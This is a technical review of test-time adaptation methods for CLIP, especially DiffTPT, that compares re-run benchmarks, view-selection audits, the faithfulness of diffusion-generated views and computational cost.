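Sheng and colleagues also tested the single-image methods on SigLIP, which has two encoders like CLIP but a different training loss. On the cross-dataset benchmarks, only TPT improved accuracy over the unmodified model, from 73.9% to 74.1%. Under natural distribution shift, TPT raised accuracy from 67.3% to 68.2%. ZERO raised it to 72.4%, but 82% of its gain over the unmodified model came from ImageNet-A.

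The methods kept their original CLIP settings, which may explain some of the weak results with SigLIP. Both re-runs of DiffTPT used CLIP, so its value for other models remains unknown.

#### Confidence and deliberate attacks

Every method whose calibration error was measured made CLIP's confidence less reliable. TPT raised calibration error by about 10 points on ImageNet and its variants, and by 5.6 points on the cross-dataset benchmarks. Sheng and colleagues also hid half the classes and measured how well confidence separated images of the hidden classes from the rest. TPT lowered this score from 66.2 to 64.6, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

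Their results on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors, depend on which images a method uses for its final answer. With ViT-B/16, accuracy on adversarial images was 1.8% for CLIP and 1.9% for TPT, which classifies the altered image at the end. ZERO, which answers from the views, reached 37.7%, and MTA reached 26.1%. DiffTPT also classifies the altered image at the end, so it probably shares TPT's weakness. It also generates its views from an embedding of that image.

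### Weighting views instead of tuning

Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024) ran the first independent test of DiffTPT in *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*. They proposed MTA, which searches CLIP's embedding space for the point where the views cluster most densely, then classifies that point instead of the original image. MTA keeps the prompt fixed and needs only the embeddings, so it also works when a user can't run gradient descent on the model.

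Let $f_n$ be the embedding of view $n$ and $p_n$ its prediction. MTA looks for a centre $m$ and a set of weights $u_n$, which are positive and add up to 1, that minimise

$$-\sum_n u_nK(f_n-m)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{n\neq k}(p_n\cdot p_k)\,u_nu_k-\lambda_uH(u)$$

$K$ is largest when a view lies at the centre $m$, so the first term favours views close to $m$. The second favours views whose predictions agree with those of other heavily weighted views. The third spreads the weights out so that no single view receives all the weight.

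The program starts with equal weights and with $m$ at the original image's embedding. It first updates the weights:

$$u_n\propto\exp\left(\frac{K(f_n-m)+\lambda\sum_{k\neq n}(p_n\cdot p_k)u_k}{\lambda_u}\right)$$

It repeats this update until the weights settle, then moves $m$ to a weighted average of the embeddings. It alternates between these two steps until neither the weights nor $m$ changes much. Zanella and Ben Ayed used $\lambda=4$ and $\lambda_u=0.2$ for every dataset.

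With these values, MTA gives much more weight to views whose predictions agree. Suppose 64 views are equally far from the centre, and CLIP is certain of "dog" on 40 and "cat" on 24. The first update gives each dog view about 150 times the weight of each cat view. MTA therefore handles isolated bad views well, but it will reinforce an error that most of the views share.

On the complete test sets with ViT-B/16, MTA averaged 61.6% accuracy under natural shift, compared with 60.8% for TPT. On the cross-dataset benchmarks, MTA averaged 64.6% and TPT 64.8%. MTA needs its weights to perform this well. Across all 15 datasets, the same search with equal weights averaged 59.9%, below CLIP's 62.1%. Selecting views by confidence raised the average to 63.3%, and using MTA's own weights instead raised it to 64.1%.

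#### Replacing crops with generated images

Zanella and Ben Ayed then followed DiffTPT's protocol, with 1,000 images per dataset and 128 views per image. They compared using only crops with using the original image, 64 crops and 63 images from a diffusion model. The table gives ViT-B/16 accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | TPT, crops | DiffTPT, crops and generated | MTA, crops | MTA, crops and generated |
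|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.15 | 67.83 | 69.11 | 69.18 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 66.17 | 65.18 | 65.71 | 64.81 |
| ImageNet-A | 51.23 | 53.43 | 55.27 | 54.50 |
| ImageNet-R | 76.88 | 76.85 | 77.48 | 76.82 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49.31 | 50.20 | 50.23 | 51.09 |
| Natural-shift average | 60.90 | 61.42 | 62.17 | 61.81 |

The comparison between the two MTA columns is close to the control experiment missing from Feng and colleagues' paper. The second column replaces 63 crops with 63 generated images, and the only other change is a slightly wider $K$ for the generated images. The swap lowered the natural-shift average by 0.4 points. DiffTPT still beat TPT by 0.5 points, but those two methods also differ in their filters and number of tuning steps.

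Both differences are small for samples of this size. If exactly one of the two methods in each comparison were correct on 10% of the images, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.5 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that generated views do harm, but it also provides no evidence that they are better than the same number of crops. ImageNet-Sketch is a possible exception, because the methods with generated images scored 0.9 points higher in both comparisons. On ImageNet-V2, they scored lower by about the same amount.

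### A later benchmark that includes DiffTPT

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, filled the gap in TTA-VLM with TTABC, a benchmark of more than 20 methods that includes DiffTPT with ViT-B/16. Besides the usual datasets, they used ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs. Their results at the most severe level of corruption and on the other benchmarks are given below in per cent.

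| Benchmark | CLIP | TPT | DiffTPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.86 | 63.06 | 61.93 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.87 | 52.12 | 50.87 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.98 | 76.52 | 76.33 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.08 | 47.94 | 47.36 |
| Natural-shift average | 57.20 | 59.91 | 59.12 |
| Cross-dataset average | 63.76 | 64.99 | 65.08 |
| ImageNet-C average | 25.51 | 25.55 | 26.07 |

DiffTPT was less accurate than TPT on all four natural-shift benchmarks. Its cross-dataset average was 0.1 points higher than TPT's, but only because it beat TPT by 2.5 points on EuroSAT. On the other nine datasets, it was 0.2 points worse on average. Feng and colleagues' original DiffTPT results also depended heavily on EuroSAT.

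On corrupted images, DiffTPT scored 0.5 points higher than TPT. Both methods did worse than CLIP on the three types of random noise, where CLIP averaged 13.6%, DiffTPT 10.7% and TPT 9.4%. On the other twelve types of corruption, DiffTPT scored 1.4 points higher than CLIP, and TPT scored 1.1 points higher.

DiffTPT's reported accuracies suggest that it ran on only a sample of ImageNet-C. All fifteen of its results there have 0, 3 or 7 as the second decimal, as they would with 3,000 images or with three runs on 1,000 images. Fifteen arbitrary figures would fit this pattern about once in 70 million times, and CLIP's and TPT's results don't fit it. A sample would also be more practical, because all 750,000 images would take half a year on one GPU at Huang and colleagues' speed of 21 seconds per image. Three of DiffTPT's four natural-shift results fit the same pattern. If those also come from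 samples, DiffTPT's deficit of 0.8 points is between one and two standard errors.

The cross-dataset figures appear to come from complete test sets. For example, 46.22% on textures corresponds to 782 of the 1,692 test images. The near-tie on those benchmarks is therefore the more reliable finding.

It is unclear how closely this version of DiffTPT matches the original. Zanella and Ben Ayed needed about two minutes on an A100 GPU to generate 63 images, nearly six times as long as Huang and colleagues took for the whole procedure. Faster hardware or fewer denoising steps could explain the difference, but so could generating fewer images. TPT also scored 0.9 points lower under natural shift than Shu and colleagues reported, so both methods may perform below their best in the shared code.

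### Subset scores in full-dataset tables

Later papers mostly repeat DiffTPT's original scores in tables alongside results that are not comparable. *BoostAdapter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists a natural-shift average of 60.52% for DiffTPT and 60.81% for TPT with ViT-B/16, but the DiffTPT figure comes from samples of about 1,000 images and the TPT figure from complete test sets.

The samples were harder, as CLIP scored 55.31% on them and 57.20% on the complete sets. On identical images, Feng and colleagues measured 59.57% for TPT, about a point below DiffTPT. In the mixed table, DiffTPT trails TPT by 0.3 points, and its gain over CLIP shrinks from 5.2 points to 3.3. Any method compared with DiffTPT in such a table gets an advantage, but the size is unknown because that method's score would also change on the samples.

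Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, list the size of every complete test set, including 50,000 images for ImageNet and 30,000 for ImageNet-R. They then print the same DiffTPT scores beside those of ten other methods, but correct the average to 60.65%.

The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) also repeats DiffTPT's scores and adds a second mismatch. Its natural-shift figures for TPT match those for TPT started from CoOp's prompt, which was learned from labelled ImageNet images. The table therefore shows TPT at 65.0% and DiffTPT at 62.6%, although DiffTPT started from the ordinary phrase "a photo of a". Because these tables repeat earlier scores, they are not independent evidence for or against DiffTPT, even when they agree.

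### Selection, averaging and tuning measured separately

Sukumar and Thayasiyam asked which part of the TPT pipeline produces its accuracy. They made 64 crop views per image, stored CLIP's embeddings of them, and changed one of the pipeline's three stages at a time. Each comparison used the same views, so random differences between crops could not affect it. They measured each stage's contribution on ImageNet-A with ViT-B/16.

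| Stage | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Selecting confident views | 18.94 |
| Combining their predictions | 2.13 |
| Taking the gradient step | −0.03 |

The first figure, 19 points, is the gain over averaging without selection. That average includes many crops that missed the object, and its accuracy is about 40%, compared with the 48% that CLIP reaches on the original images. The gain over CLIP is therefore roughly 11 points. The comparison does show that the choice of views matters far more than how the program uses them afterwards.

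Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying TPT's settings. Increasing the number of views added 3.8 points, and confidence selection added about 3.0. However, they found that further tuning also helped, raising accuracy from 52.0% after one step to 56.1% after twenty, at 15 times the running time.

This doesn't contradict the audit, because Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured the average prediction over the selected views. TPT uses its prediction on the original image, which tuning can pull towards that average. The accuracies in TTABC fit this explanation well. The starting figure of 52.0% matches TPT's result on ImageNet-A. Twenty steps brought TPT to the accuracy of ZERO, which scored 56.08% on ImageNet-A by voting over the views without tuning. DiffTPT's four steps may work in the same way.

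### Errors that a better choice of views could fix

A better selection rule can help only if some of the views are classified correctly. Sukumar and Thayasiyam call an error reducible if the average over the selected views is wrong but at least one of the 64 views gives the correct class. Between 49% and 73% of errors were reducible, depending on the dataset and backbone.

To measure how much view selection could matter, they built an oracle, a selector that knows the true label and keeps the same number of views as the real method. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 61.5% to 83.4% with ViT-B/16 and from 32.4% to 59.2% with ResNet-50. The smallest gain was 12.4 points, on ImageNet-R.

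These gaps probably exaggerate what a practical rule could recover. If the predictions for 64 views were independent random guesses among 200 classes, at least one would be right 27% of the time. With EuroSAT's ten classes, at least one would almost always be right. CLIP's errors are not random guesses, but an oracle can still pick out views that are right by luck, which a rule without labels cannot identify.

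#### Whether entropy can find the right views

Sukumar and Thayasiyam next took pairs of views from the same image, one classified correctly and one incorrectly, and checked how often entropy ranked the correct one higher. This measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Over all images, the AUC was 0.788 with ViT-B/16 and 0.738 with ResNet-50. On reducible errors, it was 0.503 and 0.501.

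They recognised that the definition of a reducible error could by itself produce this result. The average follows the confident views, so picking images where the average is wrong also picks images where confident views are wrong. As a control, they split the 64 views at random, used one half to decide whether the image counted as a reducible error, and calculated the AUC on the other half. The results differed by at most 0.003 from those without the split.

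The split prevents the same views from being used twice, but it doesn't fully remove the problem because both halves come from one photograph. If a misleading background makes CLIP confidently wrong on the first half, it will probably do the same on the second. The group also excludes most images where entropy ranks the views well, because the method classified them correctly. A chance-level score is therefore less surprising than it looks, but it still means that entropy helps little with the remaining errors.

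Accuracy on those errors is a more practical measure. Selecting views by entropy classified 20.2% of the images correctly, compared with 17.2% for random selection and 84.0% for the oracle. Entropy therefore achieved about 4.5% of the oracle's improvement over random selection. Its advantage over random selection was 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.7), so it was weakly useful.

Entropy ignores which class a view favours. To estimate how much this loses, Sukumar and Thayasiyam trained two regression models to judge views. One received the class probabilities in their usual order, and the other received them sorted by size, which removes the information about which class each belongs to. Keeping that information improved accuracy by an average of 8.6 points and helped in all 40 combinations of dataset and model. Both regressions were trained on true labels, so the result measures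 the information available but doesn't provide a zero-shot method.

#### What this implies for similarity filters

Sukumar and Thayasiyam also ranked views by statistics of their embeddings, such as their similarity to the original image and how central they were among the other views. On reducible errors, these statistics scored 0.454 with ViT-B/16 and 0.468 with ResNet-50, slightly worse than chance, plausibly because the original image is often misclassified in these cases and the views closest to it are misclassified in the same way.

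DiffTPT's similarity filter uses the same kind of measurement to choose which generated images to keep. The audit suggests that the filter may discard some images that could correct a mistake. But a crop always shows part of the real photograph, whereas a generated image can show a different object, and similarity may be a good way to detect this. DiffTPT also removes only the least similar fifth of its generated images, so a weak ranking among the rest would do limited harm.

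MTA also favours central views. Sukumar and Thayasiyam didn't run it but name it as the first comparison they would add. MTA's success on the complete test sets is compatible with their finding, since a score can work well on most images and still fail on the remaining errors.

### Why the gradient step does so little

The gradient of the entropy objective helps explain why tuning left the average almost unchanged. Let $z_n(a)$ be the score that view $n$ gives to class $a$, and $p_n(a)$ the corresponding probability. For an average over $N$ selected views, the objective pushes this score in proportion to

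$$-\frac{\partial H(\bar p)}{\partial z_n(a)}=\frac{p_n(a)}{N}\sum_{b}p_n(b)\,\big[\log\bar p(a)-\log\bar p(b)\big]$$

Each term compares class $a$ with another class $b$. The difference between the logarithms pushes towards whichever class has the higher average probability, even if its lead is unreliable. The product $p_n(a)\,p_n(b)$ is large only when the view is undecided between the two. It is 0.24 for a view split 60 to 40 and about 0.01 for one split 99 to 1. Confidence selection therefore keeps the views that contribute least to the gradient.

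The formula also shows that lowering the entropy need not make the views agree, even though Shu and colleagues chose the objective to make them agree. Sukumar and Thayasiyam constructed an example with three views and four classes in which a step lowered the entropy of the average from 1.0714 to 1.0699 while the disagreement between the views rose slightly. The views would have to agree if the entropy reached zero, but one small step leaves it far above zero.

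Adam's first step keeps only the sign of the gradient, which weakens the signal further. The views also influence the prompt almost entirely along one direction, so they can do little to correct it in detail.

This analysis describes the push on the scores, but the scores can move differently because changing the prompt alters all the classes at once. They moved in the predicted direction only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The measured contribution of −0.03 points is therefore stronger evidence than the formula. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found the same with MEMO, an older method that tunes the network's own weights. Its gradient step did not improve the average prediction in any of 54 configurations.

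### Ranking crops by their area

If CLIP's response to a view contains too little information for selection, a measurement from elsewhere might help. The program that makes the crops already knows how much of the image each one covers, from 8% to 100%. Sukumar and Thayasiyam ranked the views by this area and combined the ranking with the one from entropy:

$$\text{score}_n=(1-\omega)\,r_n^{\text{entropy}}+\omega\,r_n^{\text{area}}$$

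Here, $r_n$ is a view's rank among the 64, with higher ranks for lower entropy and larger area. The parameter $\omega$ controls the balance between entropy and area, and the rule keeps the highest-scoring views.

With ViT-B/16, it raised average accuracy across 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%. Accuracy improved on 14 of them, with seven of the gains statistically significant, and fell by 0.8 points on Textures. Tsallis entropy, a different confidence measure, reached 63.6% without using the area.

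The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new rule because Sukumar and Thayasiyam tuned both $\omega$ and the number of views to keep, but left ordinary entropy selection at its published setting. They chose the values by five-fold cross-validation, which avoids tuning and testing on the same images but still requires labels. They did not separate the benefit of the area from that of keeping a different number of views.

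How well area ranked the views on reducible errors predicted which datasets would benefit. Its rank correlation with the eventual gain was 0.95, or 0.88 when the two were measured on separate images. The paper describes this prediction as label-free, but determining which views are correct also requires labels. Both of the paper's proposed explanations for why area helps failed in its own tests.

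The rule has no obvious equivalent for DiffTPT's generated images, which have no crop area and differ only in their random noise. 1S-DAug also selects a distortion for each view, and the distortion's size could serve as a similar signal.

### Running the audit on generated views

Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested only crops, so their results don't show how entropy or similarity would rank generated images. Their experimental design would work for generated images with few changes.

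1. For each test image, the program generates 63 images and stores CLIP's embeddings of them, along with those of 127 crops.
2. It compares three pools of equal size: crops alone, generated images alone, and a mixture.
3. For each pool, it adds the similarity filter, confidence selection, averaging and the four tuning steps one at a time. It records the answers from both the average and the original image.
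4. It splits the generated views in half, uses one half to identify reducible errors, and measures on the other half how well entropy and similarity rank the correct views.
5. It repeats the ranking test on all images that unmodified CLIP gets wrong, so that the choice of images doesn't depend on entropy selection.

An AUC for similarity clearly above 0.5 would support DiffTPT's filter, while a value below 0.5 would mean that the filter tends to remove the wrong images. Comparing the pools would separate the effect of generated images from that of using more views. At two minutes per test image, generating views for 2,000 ImageNet-A images would take just under three days on one A100, and the stored embeddings could be reused for every comparison.

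## Tests of whether generated images keep the right content

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DiffTPT's generator produces some misleading images, but they infer from their filter settings that the images are highly faithful. They didn't count how many showed the right content. The closest available count is from Bansal and Grover, whose annotators found the intended class in only 54% of the images that Stable Diffusion generated from CLIP image embeddings.

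### How a generated view goes wrong

ViT-B/16 takes 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and returns an embedding of 512 numbers. CLIP's training rewards the encoder for keeping information that distinguishes one caption from another, and few web captions mention petal shapes or aircraft windows. *un²CLIP* (2025) retrains the encoder by running a generator of this kind in reverse. The retrained encoder captures finer detail, so the ordinary embedding must leave some of it out.

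The generator fills in details missing from the embedding with whatever was typical in its training data. Suppose the embedding of an Alaskan malamute fits both malamutes and huskies, and nine in ten training pictures with such an embedding show huskies. A well-trained generator will draw a husky in about 57 of its 63 views of the malamute.

The generator can also fail to reproduce the object, for instance when a busy background dominates the embedding. *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* (2025), which classifies photographs by comparing them with generated images of each class, lists wrong categories and poor composition as typical failures of diffusion models.

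A third possibility is that the diffusion model keeps the object but changes the style, turning a pencil sketch of a dog into a photograph of one. This may even help CLIP, since photographs are often easier for it to classify, but the prompt then adapts to photographs instead of sketches.

*The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) starts with 1,000 photographs and feeds each generated picture back into the encoder for six rounds, which makes the loss of content easier to see. With the standard embedding, a surfer turned into coloured stripes and a pizza into abstract red and green patterns. DiffTPT runs only one round, so its errors should be much milder.

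### A confident mistake in the average

Suppose the test image is a dim photograph of a malamute, and the generator produces one faithful picture of the malamute and one picture of a husky. The predictions below are invented.

| View | Malamute | Husky | Wolf | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop 1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Crop 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Generated malamute | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
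| Generated husky | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

If confidence selection keeps three of the four views, it drops the generated malamute and keeps the husky. The average is then 0.40 malamute, 0.53 husky and 0.06 wolf. If it had kept the malamute, which is the faithful image, instead of the husky, the average would have been 0.56, 0.32 and 0.13. Tuning on the first average raises the score for husky, which may change the prediction for the original photograph to husky if its malamute and husky scores were close.

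*Consistency Regularization for Test-time Prompt Tuning* (2024) describes the underlying problem. The average of two predictions that disagree can differ greatly from both, and TPT then lowers the entropy of that average. A majority vote over the same three views would still give malamute.

The similarity filter may not catch this mistake, because CLIP could easily place a husky in the same pose and light closer to the test image than a malamute in fresh snow.

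One bad image matters less when more views are averaged. DiffTPT probably averages about 34 views, 15 of them generated. If every other view gave malamute 0.60 and husky 0.32, it would take nine views confidently classified as husky to put husky ahead. Occasional errors therefore do little harm, but an error the generator makes most of the time can change the answer.

### What DiffTPT's filter tests show

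Feng and colleagues provide two kinds of direct evidence, which are example pictures and accuracy at different filter settings.

The example images are grouped by which filter rejected them. The authors describe those that only the similarity filter rejected as having "deviated from the main target content". Confidence selection removed other bad images that the similarity filter had passed, so each filter can catch mistakes that the other misses. But there are only a handful of examples, and no count of the bad images that passed both filters or the good ones that either filter rejected.

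Feng and colleagues varied the share of views that each filter keeps. Accuracy rose as the similarity filter kept more of the generated images, and it fell once the entropy-based confidence filter kept more than half of the views. The best settings kept 80% by similarity and 30% by entropy. They conclude that "only a small amount of data is filtered out" and that the generated images must therefore be faithful.

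I don't think the inference works, for two reasons.

The two filters together are strict. If both apply to the generated images, as seems likely, only about 15 of the 63 survive. A loose similarity filter can also give the best results even when many images are wrong. If half of them are wrong, and similarity to the test image is unrelated to which half, keeping 80% leaves about 25 right and 25 wrong, while keeping 40% leaves about 13 right and 12 wrong. The looser filter does better in this case because the stricter one discards views without improving the mix.

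A best setting of 80% could therefore mean either that most of the images are faithful or that the filter can't separate faithful images from unfaithful ones. Feng and colleagues' explanation that strict filtering removes too much useful information is compatible with both. The second is a real possibility because, in the audit of crops, similarity ranked the correct views slightly worse than chance on the errors that mattered.

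### Why CLIP is a weak judge of these images

Because DiffTPT's generator and its similarity filter both rely on CLIP embeddings, they can make the same mistakes.

Bansal and Grover generated 50,000 pictures from ImageNet's class names, gave them to several classifiers, and found signs of such agreement. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
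| ResNeXt-101, trained on ImageNet | 79.3 | 55.9 |
| MaxViT-XL, tuned on ImageNet | 88.3 | 68.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, tuned on ImageNet | 81.3 | 64.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 68.3 | 71.9 |

Only zero-shot CLIP did better on the generated images. Bansal and Grover attribute this to Stable Diffusion's use of a CLIP encoder, which aligns the generator with the classifier. An unfamiliar style can also cause errors, so the other classifiers' drops in accuracy don't measure wrong content alone. A ResNeXt-101 trained on both real and generated images reached 89.0% accuracy on the generated ones, so most of them contain something that identifies the intended class. However, the classifier may also have learned the generator's recurring mistakes as cues.

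Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 2.0 in *CNS-Bench* to generate images of ImageNet classes in 14 styles and weather conditions, such as cartoon, tattoo and heavy snow. They labelled by hand which images no longer showed the class, then tested filters against those labels.

| Filter | Wrong images removed | Correct images removed | Filter accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity to a caption | 90% | 36% | 65% |
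| Four tests combined | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The combined filter rejects a picture that fails at least two of four tests. Two tests compare the picture with captions, and the other two use CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, to compare it with its unaltered version. The experiment doesn't isolate DINOv2's contribution, but DiffTPT could add a DINOv2 comparison without needing labels.

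CLIP's filter removes many more correct images than wrong ones because few of the images were wrong. If the accuracy figures count every labelled image equally, about 4% were wrong, so out of 1,000 images the filter would remove 36 wrong ones and about 346 correct ones. The 4% figure doesn't apply to DiffTPT, because the generator tested here was given the class name.

The correct pictures that CLIP filtering removes tend to be the ones that are hard to classify. Dünkel and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's accuracy fell less under shift on the CLIP-filtered set than on the hand-labelled set. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) found a related bias on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Pictures with high CLIP scores were closer to the typical examples of a class than to the varied ones, and this held for all three encoders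 used to measure distance. Both results come from comparing pictures with captions, but DiffTPT, which compares them with the test image, may have a similar bias.

### Filtering on class scores

IT3A's filter compares class scores, so it should reject the generated husky in the malamute example unless CLIP also classified the original photograph as a husky.

*Diffusion-Enhanced Test-time Adaptation with Text and Image Augmentation* shows examples of rejected pairs, some with a bad picture and some with an unsuitable template, but gives no error rates. It also doesn't compare the old and new filters on the same views, so the benefit of changing the filter is unknown.

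The threshold tests used the texture dataset and ImageNet-A. Accuracy on textures reportedly peaked when confidence selection kept 80% of the pairs, and accuracy on ImageNet-A kept rising as it kept more. But IT3A's default for confidence selection is 30%. The paper's description may mix up confidence selection and the similarity filter, whose default is 80%. If the description is correct, the 30% default is too strict for both datasets. For the similarity filter, the paper reports only a trade-off between the number of pairs and their quality.

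### What people saw in the pictures

The remaining evidence is indirect because it comes from other uses of generated images. The human study by Bansal and Grover is the closest to DiffTPT. They took photographs from ten ImageNet classes and generated new pictures in three ways, for a total of 40 images including the originals. Without knowing the source of each image, twenty annotators judged whether it contained the intended class and rated how good it looked from 1 to 5. The last row shows how widely CLIP's embeddings spread within a class, measured on a larger set of images.

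| | Real photographs | From class name | From image embedding | From image and class name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended class present | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Quality | 4.52 | 4.20 | 2.96 | 3.80 |
| Variety | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The third column uses the image-variation pipeline that DiffTPT's code appears to rely on. If 54% of DiffTPT's generated views also kept the right content, about 29 of the 63 would be wrong. Even if all 13 views removed by the similarity filter were wrong ones, 16 wrong views would remain among the other 50, and confidence selection would have to remove them.

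The figure is very uncertain because each column covers only about ten images. If each image were clearly right or clearly wrong, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 30 points either way. The pipeline's resizing problem, which Lambda describes in its model card, may also have lowered the scores. DiffTPT would have the same problem if it ran the same code.

The image-embedding method also produced the most varied images, slightly more varied than real photographs. But images of the wrong object also raise this measure, so a high value doesn't prove that the variety is useful.

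A generator that starts from a noisy copy of the photograph can keep more of its content. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026), which compares methods for producing training images, describes the drawback of this approach.

*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* found that adding only 10% or 30% of the full noise largely preserved the meaning of the original image but introduced little new content. It chose 90% for datasets with clearly distinct classes. That much noise is safer in training, where the class is already known, than at test time.

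### Training classifiers on generated images

Bansal and Grover also trained classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes, using the real photographs and an equal number of generated images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three networks.

| Training images | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 28.6 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Plus images from image embeddings | 32.2 | 50.0 | 57.6 |
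| Plus images from "a photo of a [class]" | 35.7 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| Plus images from noisy photographs and class names | 46.7 | 71.4 | 66.0 |

The paper reports an average of 59.5% for image embeddings, but the five entries it lists average 57.6%. Generating from image embeddings, as DiffTPT does, therefore added 1.4 points, less than a third of what the plain photo caption added, and almost nothing on ImageNet-R. Bansal and Grover blame poor depiction of the objects and low image quality. However, wrong images do more harm in training than in DiffTPT, because each wrong training image has a label that doesn't fit it.

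Generated images were also a poor substitute for real ones for training. A ResNeXt-50 trained on 1.3 million images generated from class names scored 32.4% on real ImageNet photographs, compared with 78.4% when trained on real ones. Training on both kinds gave the same 78.4% on ImageNet and raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 42.2% to 56.2%. These results give some support to DiffTPT's decision to keep crops alongside the generated views.

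### Classes that differ in small details

Generators make more mistakes on rare and specialised subjects. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) tested five commercial generators on 30 prompts each, covering architectural styles, elements and building types, and checked four images per prompt. Depending on the generator, all four images were correct for 27% to 40% of the prompts and all four were wrong for 20% to 63%. All four images were correct more often for common subjects than for rare ones.

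These errors cluster by subject. If a generator were equally reliable on every prompt, getting all four images right for 27% of prompts would mean that each image had a 72% chance of being right. All four would then be wrong for fewer than 1% of prompts, but the observed rate was 20% or more. Most of DiffTPT's 63 views of a rare aircraft or flower could likewise be wrong, and averaging can't correct that. The generators in this study worked from text, so these rates don't apply to DiffTPT.

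*TaxaAdapter* (2026), a study of generated pictures of species, reports that standard image metrics respond mainly to colour and texture and correlate poorly with the traits that define a species. Because expert descriptions of those traits are hard to obtain in large numbers, the study uses one model to caption real and generated pictures and a language model to summarise the captions for each species. It then compares the summary for the real pictures with the summary for the generated ones. This scores each species as a whole, but DiffTPT needs a check that each individual view is correct.

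### How CLIP responds to synthetic images

A picture of the right object could still mislead CLIP if the model reacted to its synthetic look. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) compared real and generated images along the direction between the embeddings of a sentence describing a real image and one describing a generated image. With CLIP ViT-L/14, the average generated image lay only 0.3 standard deviations from the average real one. With two newer encoders, the gap was 2.1 standard deviations for PE-Core and 2.4 for MoE-ViE. The small gap with CLIP is fairly reassuring for DiffTPT when it uses CLIP, although real and generated images could differ in other directions. With a newer encoder, a synthetic look might affect the filters and predictions much more.

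*Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) found that CLIP's averaged text embeddings were more similar to generated images than to real ones. This bias could affect classification only if it favoured some classes over others, because raising an image's similarity to every class name by the same amount leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

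The gap also depends on the generator. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) tested vision-capable chat models on pictures of 100 cultural facts. Their accuracy was about 21 points lower on images from Gemini 2.0 Flash than on real photographs, but only 1.7 points lower on images from Gemini 2.5 Flash. DiffTPT's generator is older than either, so a newer one might produce more faithful views. But the Gemini models worked from written descriptions, while DiffTPT's generator works from an image embedding, and a better generator can't restore details that the embedding has lost.

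No one has published the share of DiffTPT's or IT3A's generated views that people would label correctly, before or after filtering. To measure this share, people could label ten views for each of 200 test images. That would take 2,000 judgements per benchmark, only slightly more than the 1,600 answers Bansal and Grover collected. Even if each image's views were all correct or all wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. The same labels would also show how many wrong views each filter removes and how many correct ones it discards.

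## Running time and cheaper sources of variety

DiffTPT takes about 360 times as long as TPT. Feng and colleagues needed 6 seconds to process ten test images with TPT and 36 minutes with DiffTPT and the standard version of Stable Diffusion. Nearly all the extra time goes into generating 63 pictures for every test image. Faster generators could bring this down to a few seconds, but several methods that generate no pictures take about a tenth of a second per image and have higher reported accuracy.

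### What 36 minutes amounts to

Thirty-six minutes for ten images is 216 seconds per image, compared with 0.6 seconds for TPT. At that rate, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 125 days on one GPU, while TPT would take a little over eight hours. A sample of 1,000 images takes 60 hours, and sampling 1,000 from each of the 15 datasets takes 37.5 days. These running times probably explain why Feng and colleagues used samples for their main comparison.

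On the natural-shift benchmarks, DiffTPT correctly classifies about 22 more images per 1,000 than TPT with ResNet-50, and about 11 more with the stronger ViT-B/16. Each additional correct answer therefore takes about 2.7 GPU-hours with ResNet-50 and 5.5 with ViT-B/16.

Feng and colleagues also state that the original Stable Diffusion needs 70 seconds to generate ten images. At that rate, 63 images would take 441 seconds, about twice the 216 seconds implied by the 36 minutes. Memory-efficient attention, a more efficient way of running part of the network, may explain the difference. They say it doubles the speed, which would cut 441 seconds to about 220. They may have used it for one measurement and not the other, but they don't say so.

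The ratio of 360 also depends on the number of classes. Whenever the prompt changes, the text encoder has to process every class name again, so tuning takes longer with 1,000 classes than with ten, while generation takes the same time. Feng and colleagues don't name the dataset they timed, so TPT could be much slower on ImageNet than in their measurement.

### Later timings leave out the images

Two later papers report much shorter times for DiffTPT. *BoostAdapter*, in which Zhang and colleagues present a rival method, gives 0.10 images per second on an RTX 3090. *ETTA* (Dastmalchi, An and Cheraghian, 2025) gives 51 hours and 15 minutes for ImageNet's 50,000 images on an A6000, using ResNet-50. The table converts all three sets of timings to seconds per test image.

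| GPU | TPT | DiffTPT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (original paper) | 0.6 | 216 | 360 |
| RTX 3090 (BoostAdapter paper) | 3.4 | 10 | 2.9 |
| A6000 (ETTA paper) | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

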